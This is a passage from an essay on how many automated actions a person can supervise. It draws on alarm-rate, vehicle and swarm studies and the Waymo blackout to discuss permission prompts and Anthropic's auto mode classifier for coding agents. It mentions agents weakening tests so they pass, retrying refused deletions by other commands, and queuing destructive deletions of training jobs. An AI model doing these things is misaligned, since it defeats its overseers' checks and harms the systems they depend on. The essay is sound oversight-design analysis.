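The limits are also less settled than the table suggests. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands write that an operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour over a long period, and that more than 30 is very likely too demanding. They chair the committee responsible for ISA-18.2, but they acknowledge that not everyone agrees with these numbers and that the complexity of the response matters. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of EEMUA 191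 to a 1997 report for the British safety regulator.

A consortium of plant operators and equipment makers later asked Louisiana State University to run controlled experiments on whether the limits were right. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes the two studies that followed. In the first, engineering and construction students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20.

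*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes the second study, in which 25 pipeline and refinery operators ran one-hour scenarios at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where a queue began to form. In a thesis with the same title, Buddaraju (2011) found a significant difference in response time between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms.

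Simple arithmetic would predict the queue. Fifteen alarms at 19 seconds each take 285 of the 600 seconds in ten minutes, or about 48%. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each would take 780 seconds, more than the operator has. The 780-second figure may overstate the work, because a response time can include time an alarm spent waiting.

Operators in this experiment therefore fell behind at about 30 times the long-term target. They could handle so many alarms mainly because they had nothing else to do, whereas a real operator also monitors and adjusts the plant, talks to colleagues and keeps records. Chemical Processing calls the official limits conservative but describes the experimental result as an upper limit. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute, half the rate at which responses slowed. According to Chemical Engineering's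 *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

Experience made a difference only at the higher alarm rate. Students and professionals performed about equally well at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A manager who tests reviewers at a comfortable pace may not find out who can handle a surge.

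People can keep up with a much faster stream if each item needs less thought. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 people sort alarm messages by matching them against a short list of targets. The messages arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. People detected targets equally well at 4 and 8 seconds, but less well at 1 second. One message every 4 seconds is about six times the rate the pipeline operators could handle, which was 25 alarms in ten minutes.

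The share of messages that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) made no difference, although the rare-target effect suggests it should. The experiment had only five people in each combination of pace and share, so it could easily have missed such an effect. Stanton and colleagues concluded that an absolute rate would be difficult to set, because the best rate depends on the information, the context, the person's skill and their other duties.

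### Five vehicles, without intervention

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. Some commercial plans assume more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, argue that findings differ because most studies combined two jobs, noticing that a vehicle needs help and giving that help. Their experiment at Coventry University tested only the first.

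Twenty-four participants each monitored fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 simulated vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet size. A large screen showed the view from every vehicle, with a timer for stops, a coloured border indicating risk and a short message explaining why the vehicle had stopped. Most stops were ordinary, such as those at traffic lights. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle also made a doubtful stop, such as staying put after the light turned green. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average. The participant had to decide whether the vehicle was stuck and, if so, assign it to another, hypothetical operator.

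Bogg and Birrell measured performance, perceived workload, decision-making and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on. Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. According to the article's abstract, people could manage a surge to nine vehicles for a while without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports a considerable drop. With only three vehicles, participants tended to micromanage and called for help that the vehicles did not need.

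Five vehicles produced a doubtful stop about every two minutes. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, so responding took up about 11% of their time with five vehicles and about 20% with nine. They also had to rule out ordinary stops, but much of their effort must have gone into watching the vehicles. A fan-out calculation that counted only the 13 seconds would have given a limit of about 46 vehicles. Plans for 30 vehicles per person are therefore more plausible if vehicles reliably signal when they need help and nobody has to watch the rest.

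The limit would be lower than five if the same person also had to solve each problem. At two minutes per doubtful stop, five vehicles would leave the person no time for monitoring. With utilisation capped at 70%, the limit would be three.

The participants also relied heavily on the vehicles' requests for help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second article on the experiment, reports that people intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task will not ask for help, so monitoring five agents could be harder than monitoring five of these vehicles.

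### A hundred robots

One person has supervised far larger groups in the field. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes military exercises at US Army urban training sites, where a single commander deployed a mixed swarm of 100 robots. The commander's workload, estimated from five components, often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted just a few minutes.

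According to Oregon State University, the commander of the 100 robots chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments while the robots carried it out. The commander did not judge each robot's actions, so the number of machines is a poor measure of the supervisor's load, which depends on how many decisions reach that person.

Mission completion is also a lenient measure, since a swarm can succeed even if several robots fail. A developer who gives one instruction to 20 coding agents makes similarly few decisions, but if one agent deletes the wrong database, good work by the other 19 does not make up for it.

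A sudden change in the size of a group can affect how well people monitor it, as can the size itself. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips, each with between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people did worse than when the previous clip had shown a swarm of the same size.

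Some participants said that sudden increases made them panic. Hunt and colleagues suggest that large jumps make people abandon systematic strategies, which resembles a drop to a lower control mode. The evidence is preliminary because they report no significance test for the pattern and asked participants about their strategies only after the task. They also note that the manageable number of robots varies so much with task and interface that a universal limit would be impractical.

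### Floods behind a moderate average

An average alarm rate can look acceptable while supervision is failing. Chemical Engineering gives the example of a plant with 16.5 alarms an hour, which is below its action limit of 18 but includes long periods at an unacceptable rate. Chemical Processing cites a study in which 95% of operators' consoles had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes. Professionals in the pipeline experiment were already falling behind at 30 alarms in ten minutes.

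An Australian gas plant that exploded in September 1998, killing two people, had 300 to 400 alarms a day. Operators routinely ignored them, even though they averaged only two or three every ten minutes. In one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms at a rate of 12 a minute, according to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group.

### The Waymo blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car may request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

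In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and that it had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions in the meantime and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to the depot. Waymo does not explain in the filing why requests surged about five hours after the first signals failed.

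Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and were classed as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

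At least three cars obstructed emergency services. SFCTA reports that cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline for first responders. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a conference with the regulator in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction but withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

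Overloaded assistants may not have been the only cause. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Some cars may therefore have had trouble reaching an assistant. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had problems.

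Waymo has not disclosed how many cars each assistant handled, and its accounts do not include the number of requests, so outsiders cannot calculate the request rate at which the system failed. But the cars navigated dark traffic signals for hours before the requests began arriving close together.

A hypothetical example shows why supervision suffers so much when requests arrive together. Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants, each car asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants are busy two-thirds of the time, which is within the usual margin. If a blackout makes 400 cars ask at the same moment, those requests add only 6% to the total for an eight-hour shift, but the last car waits almost 20 minutes, even if no other car asks for help.

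The basic queueing formula would not account for this because it assumes independent requests. Delays can also cause more delays. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so one late answer could hold up several cars.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It also told city officials in March 2026 that it had created a triage system to prioritise operational problems. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This change addresses the cause of the surge most directly, because one judgement about the power supply can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers.

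Coding agents can also need help all at once, since an expired password, a broken test server or a faulty update might stop 20 of them within a minute. The agents could wait for an answer, as the cars did, but the systems they were changing may not work in the meantime. If an agent stops halfway through replacing a payment system, customers may be unable to pay until someone answers.

### A conversion for software agents

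A rough limit for a reviewer of coding agents follows from the time each review takes:

actions judged per hour = 3,600 × utilisation ÷ seconds per review

A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per action and spends 70% of the time reviewing can judge 84 actions an hour, or one every 43 seconds. Three agents that each act every 10 seconds produce 1,080 actions an hour, so the reviewer can judge less than 8% of them.

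Thirty seconds is a reasonable starting point for the review time, since the pipeline operators took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm and the Coventry participants took 13 seconds per response. But many of an agent's actions need only a glance, while an unfamiliar script can take minutes. The table shows how the result changes with the review time, again at 70% utilisation.

| Time per review | Actions judged per hour | Share of 1,080 actions |
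|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 504 | 47% |
| 13 seconds | 194 | 18% |
| 30 seconds | 84 | 8% |
| 1 minute | 42 | 4% |
| 3 minutes | 14 | 1% |

To judge all 1,080 actions, the reviewer would have to spend no more than 2.3 seconds on each.

Interruptions reduce these numbers further. If calls and messages take up 15 minutes of every hour, the limit falls from 84 to 63. If the reviewer also needs 10 seconds per request to recall what the agent was doing, the limit falls to 47, or just over 4% of the total.

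Higher stakes call for longer reviews and more spare reviewer time. For actions that could destroy data, a team might allow three minutes per review and keep the reviewer busy only half the time, so that urgent requests are less likely to wait. That limits the agents to 10 actions an hour. For minor edits, the team might accept five seconds per review and 90% utilisation, which raises the limit to 648 actions an hour, about 65 times as many for the same reviewer and agents.

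Many actions, such as reading a public web page, need no review. If nine out of ten could safely go unreviewed, reviewing the remaining 108 an hour at 30 seconds each would still take 90% of a reviewer's time.

### Why no single limit follows

A limit on actions per hour treats all actions as equal, but the difficulty of a task greatly affects how fast people can do it. In the two alarm experiments, people could match messages to a list far faster than they could deal with faults on a pipeline. A team could allow for this by measuring its own review times, but an average would still hide differences between commands.

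Actions also differ in how soon someone has to judge them. Plant engineers consider this when they set alarms. The British safety regulator HSE says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that the operator should have enough time to respond before the problem escalates. If the old version of a file is easy to restore, a reviewer can check an edit an hour later, or check 50 such edits together. A reviewer needs to check an email to customers before the agent sends it.

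Even a few irreversible actions can be too many if they arrive together. Suppose 5 of the 1,080 actions are irreversible and each takes three minutes to judge. They need 15 minutes of the reviewer's hour, which is easy to fit in if they are spread out. If all five arrive at once, the last one waits 12 minutes for review to begin. A more useful limit for such actions would therefore be the longest acceptable wait during the worst expected burst.

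Supervision can also fail at two action rates. The first is the rate above which a reviewer can't read every action. At 30 seconds per review, that limit is 120 actions an hour for someone who never pauses, or 84 with the usual margin.

The second is the rate at which judgement becomes reactive, which may be lower. A reviewer who judges 84 actions an hour has 18 minutes to spare, but if the requests are evenly spaced, this time comes in gaps of about 13 seconds. That may be enough to follow a checklist, but it is too short to reconsider whether the agent is pursuing the right goal. The model also predicts that people choose differently when they feel short of time, which can happen while they are still keeping up. Repetition may weaken judgement too. Testers' catch rate had dropped to about 5% by 50 prompts, which a reviewer at this pace reaches in 36 minutes.

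The pipeline operators are a counterexample. At the highest alarm rates they could no longer keep up, but they still answered high- and medium-priority alarms in about the same time and saved time on the low-priority ones. They seem to have planned this rather than reacted to whatever appeared last. Every alarm came with a priority, so they did not have to work out which ones to neglect. A developer facing a row of permission prompts usually lacks that advantage.

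A team can estimate the first rate by timing a few dozen unhurried reviews. Estimating the second would require a test with misleadingly named requests, because a reactive reviewer may still answer every request on time.

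## Asking a person before each action

Management by consent, which makes the agent wait for approval, is the most direct remedy when an agent acts faster than its supervisor can judge. Permission prompts are the only type of safeguard in the classification from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that pauses the agent so that a person can decide.

### The case for consent

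Consent matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Someone reading a log can find out that an agent has emailed every customer, but only a check beforehand can prevent it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for governing agents in large organisations that can let an agent start an operation but pause it until a person authorises it. Such operations include permanently blocking a bank account, sending sensitive information outside the organisation and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

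Requiring consent also gives authority to the person who is responsible. Olson describes a "double bind" in which people are responsible for a system but lack the authority to take every necessary action. One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed during a demonstration flight in France in 1988. By Olson's account, the pilot could not override the aircraft's pre-programmed limits during a low, slow pass that its designers had not foreseen. A developer who can refuse any command before it runs has more authority than that pilot did.

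People who supervise machines tend to want to be asked before each action. In a survey published in 2000, Olson and the psychologist Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

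Drone operators made similar comments in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment with four levels of automation. One participant who could only veto the drone's choices wrote, "I [would] rather confirm first before the drone does." Participants performed better and had less stress and a lower workload at the two higher levels (consent and veto) than at the two lower ones, so asking for consent did not cancel out the benefits of automation. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent.

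OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked users to confirm significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as email services, a watch mode also paused the agent if the user stopped watching. Watch mode covered the actions between confirmations, but software can detect only whether users are present and active, not whether they understand what the agent is doing.

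The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when a task was not critical. Olson notes that cockpit automation tends to reduce work during cruise, when pilots have little to do, and to add work during departure and arrival, when routes and altitudes change often. Requests for consent would pile up in the same busy periods.

Relaxing the consent requirement is easy to defend for non-critical tasks, where a mistake does little harm. Relaxing it under time pressure is riskier, because the system can do more without approval when the supervisor has the least time to notice a mistake. But requiring consent offers protection only if hurried supervisors can still judge what they are agreeing to.

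### Thirty pilots and eight descents

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control issued clearances (instructions on where and how high to fly), and the pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry them out. Each descent included a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

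The conflicts concerned either the goal or its execution. The table below follows the definitions in Olson and Sarter's conference paper *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) and adds examples for a coding agent.

| Conflict | Definition | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction clashes with other constraints or rules | The agent proposes a release while the company has frozen all changes |
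| Impossible goal | The instruction does not fit the current situation, such as a "descent" to a higher altitude | The agent proposes to restore a backup that does not exist |
| Execution does less than expected | The automation leaves out part of the task | A script renames a function in only half the files |
| Execution does more than expected | The automation adds something | A command meant to update one library updates all of them |
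| Execution differs from what was expected | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | The agent makes a failing test pass by weakening the test |

Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and whether the display presented clearances as text or graphics. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on execution conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

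Goal conflicts are probably easier to detect because a pilot can compare the instruction with something already known, such as the current altitude. To detect an execution conflict, the pilot has to predict what the automation will do. Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting its actions. Olson adds that pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. They check where they expect a change, so they tend to overlook an extra action whose effect appears elsewhere.

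For example, a controller may reassign an aircraft to a parallel runway. The pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer, which in some aircraft then deletes every altitude limit programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent profile, but on a parallel runway the old limits still apply. The pilot checks that the runway number is right and may then miss an altitude limit that the controller still expects the aircraft to meet.

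In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson blames the page's cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers. These pilots had found time to open the page, so more time might not have been enough.

Pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to fix it. Entering an altitude by hand may make a pilot think about it in a way that approving a preloaded one does not. But Olson cites research in which automation freed pilots from such details and gave them a better grasp of the overall route.

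Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation also made detection worse. Pilots who trust the controllers may not question an instruction. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain, since automation bias would predict the opposite. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their aircraft type were the least likely to notice the automation's mistakes, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet learned enough on the job to compensate.

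The experiment used only eight conflicts, each in its own scenario, so some of the difference between goal and execution may come from the particular conflicts the researchers chose. The review was also machine-paced, so the effect of time pressure is less certain for permission prompts, which stop the process until the person answers. The difficulty of predicting what a command will do applies more directly, because the person still faces it when the process stops.

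### A sensible goal and the wrong command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the dates on customers' invoices. The agent explains that it needs to update the date library and proposes a command that updates every library in the project. The developer agrees with the goal and approves the command. Like the pilot who checked only the runway number, the developer then checks only where they expected a change. The dates are now right, so the developer moves on without noticing that the other updates have broken the payment page.

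The crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 also had a sensible goal. They had clearance to fly directly to a point called ROZO, but were short of time because they had accepted an unexpected approach. They entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a different radio beacon, near Bogotá. According to Olson, the aircraft turned almost 180 degrees while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise that it was off course. It crashed into high ground.

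A developer has some advantages over these pilots, because the agent waits and the developer can read the full command, ask for an explanation or try the command on a copy. But the developer may have less idea of what the right action looks like. Pilots know what the controller asked for and have trained in the procedure, while people often give a task to an agent because they don't know how to do it themselves. Olson cites a study in which pilots often followed a planning aid's risky routes when the aid had not accounted for where a storm was heading. To catch such a mistake, the person has to redo part of the machine's reasoning.

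Some conflicts do not appear in any single command. For example, a developer might allow an agent to copy customer records into a reports folder for analysis, and an hour later to publish that folder on a website. Each request looks reasonable, but together they publish the customer records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this, and that a complete log reveals it only to a reviewer willing to reconstruct what happened. It proposes a ledger that restates the user's intent and shows what the pending action would complete.

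Asking a second person to approve each action is a limited safeguard. Olson reports that when two pilots check an entry, the second catches relatively few errors, because both have a similar understanding of the situation. Two developers who read the same one-line prompt are in a similar position. A second reviewer who knows a different part of the system, such as the person who runs the payment page, would probably catch more.

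A developer who refuses a bad command still has to get the agent to do the right thing. In a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75% of the reported difficulties with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools also distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command might try to delete it with another.

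Many products also let people agree in advance. In Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and the general-purpose agent Manus, users can allow an action for the rest of the session or permanently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that each such approval adds to what the agent may do without asking. A developer trying to save five seconds can therefore give up the chance to review every later action of the same kind, including those they would have had time to consider.

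### Slowing the agent down

Defenders of consent can reply that the problem is pace, which designers can change. Olson recommended procedures that leave pilots enough time to program, monitor and correct the automation. Designers of AI agents could limit how fast the agent acts, enforce a pause before each approval, or have the agent stop at set checkpoints.

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes limits that an administrator can set in advance, including budgets, access to data, and how fast an agent may call other services. The rate limit could be set at 84 actions an hour, the number that the reviewer in the earlier example could judge. It would also need a minimum gap between actions, because an agent that acts every 10 seconds could otherwise reach the hourly limit in 14 minutes. The limit would have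 to cover all the reviewer's agents together, since three agents with separate limits of 84 could produce 252 actions an hour.

Under a rate limit, an action can still run before the reviewer has judged it, so the limit does not amount to consent. An enforced pause instead slows down the reviewer by keeping the approve button inactive for a fixed time after the prompt appears. With checkpoints, the agent works freely up to a certain point, then waits for a person to review everything since the last stop.

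The table shows how much time these arrangements would require for a task of 200 10-second actions, if the reviewer always responds immediately.

| Arrangement | Total time | What can run before a person has judged it |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 33 minutes | Everything |
| Prompt before each action, 30 seconds per answer | 2 hours 13 minutes | Nothing |
| Prompt before each action, enforced minimum of 60 seconds | 3 hours 53 minutes | Nothing |
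| Rate limit of 84 evenly spaced actions an hour, no prompts | 2 hours 23 minutes | Any action the reviewer has not reached |
| Checkpoint after every 20 actions, 3 minutes per review | 1 hour 3 minutes | Up to 20 actions |
| Prompts for the 10 irreversible actions only, 3 minutes each | 1 hour 3 minutes | The 190 reversible actions |

Checkpoints take less than half as long as approving every action, and they let the reviewer see how 20 actions fit together. They are safe only if someone can undo all 20. A team could add prompts for the irreversible actions, which would bring the total to about an hour and a half. This would still be faster than approving every action, and each irreversible action would get three minutes of attention instead of 30 seconds.

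It is less clear whether slowing people down improves their judgement, though more time does help them search. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), people under low time pressure were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a separate group under high time pressure. Most of the difference came from missed targets rather than false alarms.

More time may do less to help people reject a machine's mistake. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants compared faces with help from a simulated face-recognition system and relied on it more under higher time pressure. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell from their initial to their final answers by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The differences between these drops were not statistically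 significant, but the system made only two errors at each pressure level, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of extra time. Still, most participants failed to overturn the errors even under low pressure.

Approving an agent's command is more like the face-matching task, because in both the machine has already suggested an answer. But neither experiment forced a pause on someone who was ready to respond. A developer who would click after one second has already decided not to use the available time, and might spend a ten-second pause looking at another window. Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, might have done the same.

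A delay may work better if it comes before the AI's suggestion appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, and found that they can reduce overreliance. One design made people wait for the advice, which gave them time to form their own answer. Permission prompts, by contrast, show the agent's command from the start. A coding tool could first ask the developer which files should change, then show which files the command would change.

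Pauses can also worsen the shortage of time. At ten seconds each, 100 pauses add almost 17 minutes to a task without moving its deadline, so the developer may feel more rushed, and Hollnagel's model predicts worse choices when that happens. Pauses also do little about repetition, because they don't reduce the number of harmless requests. Enforced pauses therefore make the most sense for a few irreversible actions, where an extra minute is minor compared with a possible loss.

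### Where waiting does harm

Asking for approval works best when nothing gets worse while the system waits. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and during some landings in very poor visibility pilots cannot simply take over by hand, because the task is beyond human ability. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars obstructed junctions while they waited for remote assistants. If an AI security agent finds an intruder copying files, the intruder steals more data each minute the agent waits for permission to disconnect the server.

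Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, the system either cancels the action or keeps holding it, depending on the organisation's settings. Neither choice is always safe. If an agent asks to block a bank account because it suspects fraud, waiting protects an innocent customer from losing access but gives a thief more time to empty the account.

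One solution is to split the action. The agent could freeze the account for an hour without asking, since a person can easily lift the freeze, but ask before blocking it permanently. The security agent could likewise disconnect the server immediately but ask before erasing it. This works only if the temporary step is fairly harmless, which might not be true of disconnecting a server that runs hospital equipment.

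One person cannot answer every request from a large group of agents, so designers also have to choose which actions require consent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions, letting low-risk ones run and asking a person about the rest. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. People also differ in what they want to decide for themselves, so Yan recorded separately whether a task required an action and whether the participant wanted the assistant to do it automatically, ask first or never do it. Whatever rules a designer chooses, software has to apply them to each new action, and if it classes a dangerous action as low-risk, no one gets the chance to refuse it.

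## Automatic checks, with people handling exceptions

If software has to sort actions anyway, it can also approve the routine ones and leave only the exceptions to a person. Suppose it sends the reviewer 1 in 100 of the 1,080 actions that the three agents in the earlier example take each hour. The reviewer then gets about 11 requests an hour and can spend three minutes on each, with almost half the hour left.

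Software also checks the thousandth action the same way as the first, and can do so before the action runs. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (units of software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In the experiment where human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, its check blocked 89%.

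Without automatic checks, there is often no review at all, because many users have switched off at least some of their prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started building his own filter before auto mode existed. The filter approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

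### From factory reports to air traffic control

In 1911, Frederick Taylor described a manager who relied on an assistant to mark the exceptions in a report. In the mid-1970s, researchers who studied human-machine systems gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods quote the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who described the principle in 1988 as leaving managers alone while things go according to plan and not burdening them with reports of normal conditions.

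In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to apply this idea to air traffic control. Under a proposal called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in when pilots could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too crowded. The airspace could then hold more aircraft, because controllers would no longer have to direct each one.

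Traffic managers under free flight would have a more demanding job than Taylor's managers, because they would have to take over a process that was still under way. Taylor's manager read about finished work and could take an afternoon to think about it.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without a check. Developers can usually undo these edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Users can also write rules that allow an action, forbid it or always require a prompt. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second AI model, called a classifier.

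The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the omitted text, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

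The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the first stage blocks, the second reasons through the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists the actions the classifier blocks by default, including releasing software to customers, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the organisation and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users can add limits in conversation. If they write "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code that it would otherwise allow. To lift a block, users have to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. A limit stated in conversation can be lost when the software condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything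 that needs a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The developer sees a notification and can approve the action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Once the developer approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

Unattended runs often have no prompt to return to. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the software ended these runs when they reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the software now blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing a night's work over a false alarm, but nobody may learn until morning that an agent has run into repeated trouble.

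On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Developers on every plan already start in auto mode when they open a session in newer versions of Claude Code, in a terminal or in VS Code. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a similar browser check that compares actions, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request. Management by exception is therefore spreading to people who have never written software.

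### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live customer database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

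Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

Users chose their own mode, which alone could produce such a gap. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause severe harm. The opposite bias is also plausible, because auto mode sessions can run longer, giving the agent more chances to do damage.

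Auto mode also ignores the broad rules that many users set to let the agent run almost any command, while manual mode follows them. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. If so, part of auto mode's advantage would come from ignoring these rules, which a product could do without a classifier.

Grading only flagged sessions also leaves it unclear which mode had the higher overall rate of serious harm. Anthropic does not report how often sessions in either mode were flagged, and auto mode would be worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm.

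A better test would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### An aircraft without a radio

Dekker and Woods made the classic objection to management by exception in a 1999 study. They investigated what a traffic manager's work would be like under free flight, which did not yet exist, by asking practising professionals to resolve invented "future incidents" under the proposed rules. These incidents were failures that could happen in any air traffic system.

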